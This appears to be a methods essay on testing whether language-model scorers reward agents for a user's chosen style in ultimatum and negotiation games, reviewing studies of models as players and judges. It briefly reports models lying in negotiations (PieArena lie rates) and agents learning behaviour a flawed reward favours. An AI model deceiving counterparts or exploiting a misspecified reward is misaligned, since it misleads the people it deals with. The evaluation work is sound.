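For the user who wants every offer below 60% rejected, a test might spread offers evenly from 0% to 100%, have the responder reject each one, and record whether the scorer approves. A scorer that followed convention would approve of rejecting offers below 50% and disapprove of rejecting the rest, so it would differ from the user's rule only for offers between 50% and 60%.

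The figures in this table are calculations, not experimental results.

| Scorer | Overall accuracy | Accuracy from 50% to 60% | Accuracy on all other offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the 60% rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always uses a 50% threshold | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Always uses a 30% threshold | 70% | 0% | 78% |
| Makes random mistakes one time in ten | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Approves of every rejection | 60% | 100% | 56% |

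The second and fourth scorers have the same overall accuracy, but one would train an agent that accepts all the offers the user most wanted it to refuse, and the other a nearly perfect agent.

If the model's default is 30%, the conventional verdict differs from the user's rule on every offer from 30% to 60%. The scorer with the 30% threshold then gets 0% on those offers and 100% on the rest, so its overall score is still 70%.

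The last row shows why accuracy on the disputed offers isn't enough by itself. A scorer that approves of every rejection gets all of them right without following any rule. Testing the opposite style, where the user wants every offer accepted, would reveal this. That scorer would be wrong every time, while the scorer with the 50% threshold would be right half the time and the one with the 30% threshold would be right 70% of the time.

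A scorer can also slide part of the way toward its default. If the user asks for 60% and a scorer with a default of 50% uses 56%, it gets 60% of the disputed offers right and still has an overall accuracy of 96%.

A random sample of offers is a poor way to detect any of this because it contains too few disputed offers. A set of 50 has only about five, and if the scorer gets four of those right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on disputed offers runs from 28% to over 99%. If it gets 80 out of 100 disputed offers right, the interval runs from 71% to 87%. Those 100 offers should vary in wording and in the total sum, since 100 near-copies of one question would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

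Offers near a threshold are also harder to judge, even for an unbiased scorer, so the experimenters can compare the scorer's mistakes on offers from 50% to 60% with its mistakes on offers from 60% to 70%. A scorer that applies the threshold imprecisely will make mistakes in both ranges, but one that slides toward fairness will make them only in the lower range.

The long prompt that Kwon and colleagues used for this user included an offer of $5.79 out of $10, which the user wanted rejected. Anyone who rejects $5.79 as too low should also reject $5.40, so a scorer that marks a rejection of $5.40 as wrong contradicts the user's examples. A mistake on $5.90 is more excusable, because the true threshold could have been $5.80. The best test offers for this prompt are therefore between $5.00 and $5.79.

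### Separating style from outcome in a negotiation

A negotiation has no single number that plays the part of the threshold, but experimenters can write episodes that vary the style and the outcome independently. For the stubborn style, four kinds are enough:

| Alice's proposals | Result | Stubborn? | Conventional verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same one three times | Even deal | Yes | Approve |
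| The same one three times | No deal | Yes | Disapprove |
| Three different ones | Even deal | No | Approve |
| Three different ones | No deal | No | Disapprove |

A scorer that follows the style answers yes to the first two rows, and one that follows convention answers yes to the first and third.

Suppose a scorer approves 95% of the episodes in the first row, 65% in the second, 10% in the third and 5% in the fourth. Its accuracy averages 86%, which looks good. Repeating a proposal raises the approval rate by 72.5 percentage points, so the style clearly affects the verdict. But reaching a deal also raises the rate by 17.5 points, although it should make no difference for this style.

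An agent trained on these verdicts would earn more for being stubborn when Bob gives in than when he doesn't. It would probably learn to repeat its demands a few times and then settle. A user might not mind, but it isn't what the rule rewards.

The competitive style needs a different design because its rule depends on the final score. Useful episodes include a 10–3 win for Alice, which satisfies the rule but seems unfair, and a 7–7 deal, which seems fair but doesn't satisfy the rule.

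### Checking the trained agent

An agent's play can exaggerate or hide a slide in its rewards toward fairness or cooperation. Suppose a scorer approves of rejecting a 55% offer in 60% of wordings and of accepting it in the other 40%. A fully trained DQN picks the action with the higher average reward, so it would always reject the offer, which would hide the slide. If the percentages were reversed, it would always accept, which would exaggerate the slide.

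So the trained agent needs its own checks, and the failures are more informative than the percentage of successes.

| Style | What a slide looks like | A failure with another cause |
|---|---|---|
| 60% threshold | Accepts offers from 50% to 60% | Makes mistakes on both sides of 60% |
| Competitive | Has a smaller lead and more even deals | Holds out for more until the negotiation fails |
| Stubborn | Repeats itself less and reaches more deals | Has nothing to repeat because Bob agrees at once |
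| Push-over | Finishes closer to Bob | Fails to reach a deal |

The measures for the negotiating styles are the ones Kwon and colleagues used: point lead, repetition and agreement rate. To interpret them, the experimenters also need an agent with no style and a true-reward agent, both tested against the same partner on the same items. If m is one of these measures, the share of the intended change that the language-model reward achieved is

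(m_model − m_none) / (m_rule − m_none)

For example, the share is 0.75 if the unstyled agent ties with Bob, the true-reward agent finishes 4 points ahead of him, and the agent trained on the model's verdicts finishes 3 points ahead. A low share could still come from a poor training run, so several runs are needed.

The published figures allow a rough version of this check. Kwon and colleagues' competitive and stubborn agents each reached deals no more often than Lewis and colleagues' agents trained by imitation, so the figures show no sign that the rewards pushed the agents toward agreement. However, the two projects trained their agents differently.

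Point lead combines two quantities that *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures separately, the total surplus from a deal and each side's share of it. In this benchmark, language models negotiate over business-school cases such as job offers and property sales. Each side's surplus is its payoff from the deal minus what it would get by walking away. The sum of the two surpluses is the total pie, and each side's fraction of it is its pie share.

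In DealOrNoDeal, walking away is worth 0, so a player's surplus is simply its points. Applied to the four negotiations that Kwon and colleagues print, where the largest possible total is 13, the measures come out like this:

| Style | Alice's points | Bob's points | Total as a share of 13 | Alice's pie share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | 2 | 7 | 69% | 22% |
| Push-over | 3 | 10 | 100% | 23% |
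| Competitive | 10 | 3 | 100% | 77% |
| Stubborn | 0 | 0 | 0% | – |

The versatile Alice and the push-over Alice get almost the same share of the points. The versatile one loses by 5 points and the push-over by 7 because their totals differ, so the smaller loss doesn't show that the versatile one is tougher. A slide toward fairness would move Alice's share toward 50%, while a slide toward cooperation, in the sense of solving problems together, would raise the total. A higher total needn't conflict with a competitive style.

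Zhu and colleagues also adjust for each side's role and for who speaks first. In their statistical model, the expected pie share is

logistic(difference in skill + first-speaker effect + role effect)

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If an agent has an advantage of 0.4 and the other two terms are 0, its expected share is about 60%. If its role carries a disadvantage of 0.4, the share falls to 50%, and a competitive agent looks like a fair one. Experimenters should therefore have the styled and unstyled agents play both roles equally often.

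### Greedy players in the ultimatum game

Most of the evidence on language models' leanings comes from models acting as players, not as scorers. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, had six models play 2,700 ultimatum games over $10. The prompt told each player that it was greedy, fair or selfless. Unlike in the usual game, a rejected proposer could try again, up to five offers in total, and both players got nothing if the responder rejected the last one.

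The researchers expected greedy proposers to open by asking for at least 70% and greedy responders to settle for no less than 60%. The models nearly always chose a strategy that matched their persona, and greedy proposers labelled their opening as greedy or very greedy in 896 of 899 games. But these proposers ended up with only 60–64% on average. Yadav and colleagues suggest that training for cooperative behaviour limits how selfishly a model can act, but they didn't compare the models with versions that lacked this training.

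That explanation may be right, but the shortfall comes from comparing the final split with a standard for opening offers. A greedy person who asks for 80% and faces four rejections might also settle for less.

The openings do provide some support. Greedy proposers missed their expected range by $0.62 more than fair proposers missed an even split. However, when the researchers widened the fair target from exactly 50% to anything between 30% and 70%, fair proposers came out $1.20 further from their target than greedy ones. That is hard to explain, because a wider target should be easier to hit. (A correction in October 2026 also withdrew an earlier finding that greedy proposers matched human norms better when they departed from greedy strategies.)

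A smaller test with newer models shows the deadline's role more clearly. The table shows the greedy proposer's average final share over ten games, without an added reasoning prompt.

| Model playing both sides | Fair responder | Greedy responder | Selfless responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 50% | 90% |

Yadav and colleagues describe Opus 4.8 as proposing an even split to fair and greedy responders, but their tables suggest it did so only at the end. Its opening offers were all within the greedy range, the games without the reasoning prompt lasted all five rounds, and rejected offers averaged about $2.50. It apparently kept asking for around three-quarters of the money until the last round, when another rejection would have left it with nothing.

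Against a selfless responder, the same model took $9 in the first round, so it doesn't seem reluctant to play greedily. The greedy responder did break the 60% rule by accepting $5 in the last round, but its only alternative was $0. A model maximizing only its own payoff would also have accepted.

Some results don't fit this reading. When the players were prompted to think about their own and each other's beliefs, desires and intentions, Gemini's share against a selfless responder fell from 85% to 55% and GPT-5.2's from 80% to 58%, while Opus's stayed at 89%.

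Selfless players were harder to interpret because the proposer's instructions always included the goal of maximising its own share. Even so, Opus could take the persona to extremes. When both sides were selfless, the proposer offered all $10, and the responder refused it four times before accepting.

### Selfish players in trust games

The trust game tests whether a player will risk points on a stranger and whether the stranger will repay them. In the version used in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025), both players start with 12 points. The sender passes on 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them, and the receiver gets triple that amount. The receiver can then return any amount or nothing.

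The researchers had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play both sides of the game between November 2023 and January 2024, so the results are dated, and they cover only how models act as players. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment with 82 women and classed as selfish those who had given little away in a separate game.

| Player asked to be selfish, one round | Share sent | Share returned |
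|---|---|---|
| Bard | 49% | 17% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% | 7% |
| Claude | 20% | 0% |
| Selfish people | About 49% | 18% |

All three models were too generous as senders by the textbook standard, because a selfish receiver has no reason to return anything. However, ChatGPT-4 and Claude were more selfish than the selfish people.

The receiver's choice is the clearer test, because a receiver who returns points after a single round can only lose points, whereas a sender might hope to make a profit. Claude's selfish receiver returned nothing, as the persona required. Its selfish sender still gave away an average of 2.4 points and got nothing back. Since the same chatbot played both sides, the sender may have failed to predict what a selfish partner would do, rather than preferred to share.

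Without a persona, the models sent about as much as people did but returned more, 23% to 32% compared with 17% for people. They therefore leaned toward generosity, and asking them to be selfish reversed this.

### When nobody asks for a persona

In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has no say. People keep more than two-thirds on average. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models as players and found that most centred on an even split. When they moved away from it, they usually gave away more than half. The exception was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which more often kept more than half.

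The system prompt could change how generous the models were. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, but a longer one from DeepSeek's chatbot made several models noticeably more generous, including models from other companies, although nobody had asked them to be. Small changes elsewhere in the prompt also mattered. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin".

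Most of the models were small or already old, and each one extracted the numbers from its own answers, so the exact splits may contain errors. Even so, if the no-style prompt in the three-prompt test has a different system prompt from the other two, that difference alone could change the verdicts. The test is also worth repeating in several currencies.

### Models that preferred efficiency to equality

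Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found a different tendency. They asked four models from 2024 to divide items fairly among people who valued them differently. In most of these problems, the model was an outside planner with no stake in the result, and it neither played a game nor scored anyone's play.

One problem had three items and two people. The first person valued the items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25. If the first person takes the third item and the second person takes the first, the division is perfectly equal at 35 each, but no one gets the middle item. The highest total comes from giving the first person the first and third items and the second person the middle one, which gives them 80 and 40.

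In a similar problem from an earlier study of human choices, 33% of people proposed the only perfectly equal division. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. Across the problems, the models tended to favour efficient divisions, even when the payoffs were very unequal. Telling the models that they cared about minimising inequality hardly helped. GPT-4o then produced the most equal division about 17% of the time, and the others did much worse.

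The results changed when the models only had to pick the fairest division from a list. GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 almost never chose it.

Part of the reason is probably that equal divisions are much harder to find than to recognise. The models' explanations showed them giving out items one at a time to whoever valued each most, which rarely produces an equal division.

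GPT-4o would seem indifferent to equality in one task and strongly in favour of it in the other. This is the best reason in these studies to be careful about applying results from players to scorers, because a scorer judges a finished episode, which is closer to choosing from a list than to making a proposal.

It also shows that "conventional" can mean an efficient division as well as an equal one, since both may seem reasonable. A test that assumes the model defaults to equality could miss a slide toward efficiency.

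### How well judges agree with people

Yadav and colleagues also provide some evidence about using a model as a judge. They sampled 162 turns from games played by three of their models. Three of the researchers and GPT-4o separately judged whether a player's reasoning matched its action, and whether it matched the player's greedy, fair or selfless persona.

The judge's ratings of whether a proposer's reasoning matched its offer had a correlation of 0.52 with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.03, practically none, for its ratings of whether a responder's reasoning matched the responder's persona. Even so, the judge agreed with the majority of the humans on about 75% of the samples.

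The two figures are compatible because the judge approved of nearly all the reasoning and people also found most of it consistent. In 26 of the 41 disagreements about responders, the human raters were split, and each time the judge approved of reasoning that the majority had rejected. The scorer that gets 90% right overall but none of the disputed offers has the same problem.

The judge, GPT-4o, tended to base its labels on the action rather than the character. For example, when a selfless responder accepted an offer after discussing only the proposer's motives, people marked the response as out of character because the responder never mentioned its own selflessness. GPT-4o often marked it as consistent because accepting was a valid move.

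People also found these questions difficult. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the three annotators' agreement was about 0.76 on whether reasoning matched actions, but only 0.26 on proposers' personas and 0.38 on responders'. No judge could closely match ratings that inconsistent. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better.

The pattern suggests that a style reward may work fairly well for rules about moves, such as repeating a proposal, but poorly for traits a judge has to infer, such as greed or consideration. It isn't evidence that the rewards slid toward fairness, because the judge was too lenient in general.

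PieArena uses both kinds of measurement. Software calculates the payoffs from the final contract, while a judge assesses deception and reputation. Among the models tested as players, the judge's assessments gave Gemini 3 Pro a lie rate of about 40%, GPT-5.2 about 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32%, while models from xAI had much lower rates. Zhu and colleagues collected 167 negotiations involving business students, 144 of them against a language model. Transcripts like these would be useful for checking a judge, because several people could rate the same negotiation for stubbornness or deception before the judge does.

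### The missing test of selfish and spiteful play

None of these studies has a language model reward another agent for being selfish or spiteful. The judge in Yadav and colleagues' study comes closest, since a third of the sampled turns involved greedy proposers and a third involved greedy responders. But it rated how well the reasoning fit. The published ratings are broken down by role, model and reasoning method, but not by persona, which would show whether the judge rated greedy players more strictly than fair ones.

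The ultimatum game would make a direct test easy. A selfish user wants the responder to accept any positive amount, and a spiteful user wants it to reject everything so that the proposer gets nothing. If the scorer always uses a 50% threshold, it will be right about half of the offers for each user. It will wrongly approve of rejecting low offers for the selfish user and wrongly disapprove of rejecting high offers for the spiteful user.

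The two users should receive prompts of the same length and clarity that describe the style in words and give no threshold for the model to copy. If the model scored the selfish episodes correctly and the spiteful ones badly, the most likely cause would be a bias against approving of harm, since both rules are equally simple. Training one agent on each set of scores would show whether that bias is strong enough to change how an agent plays.
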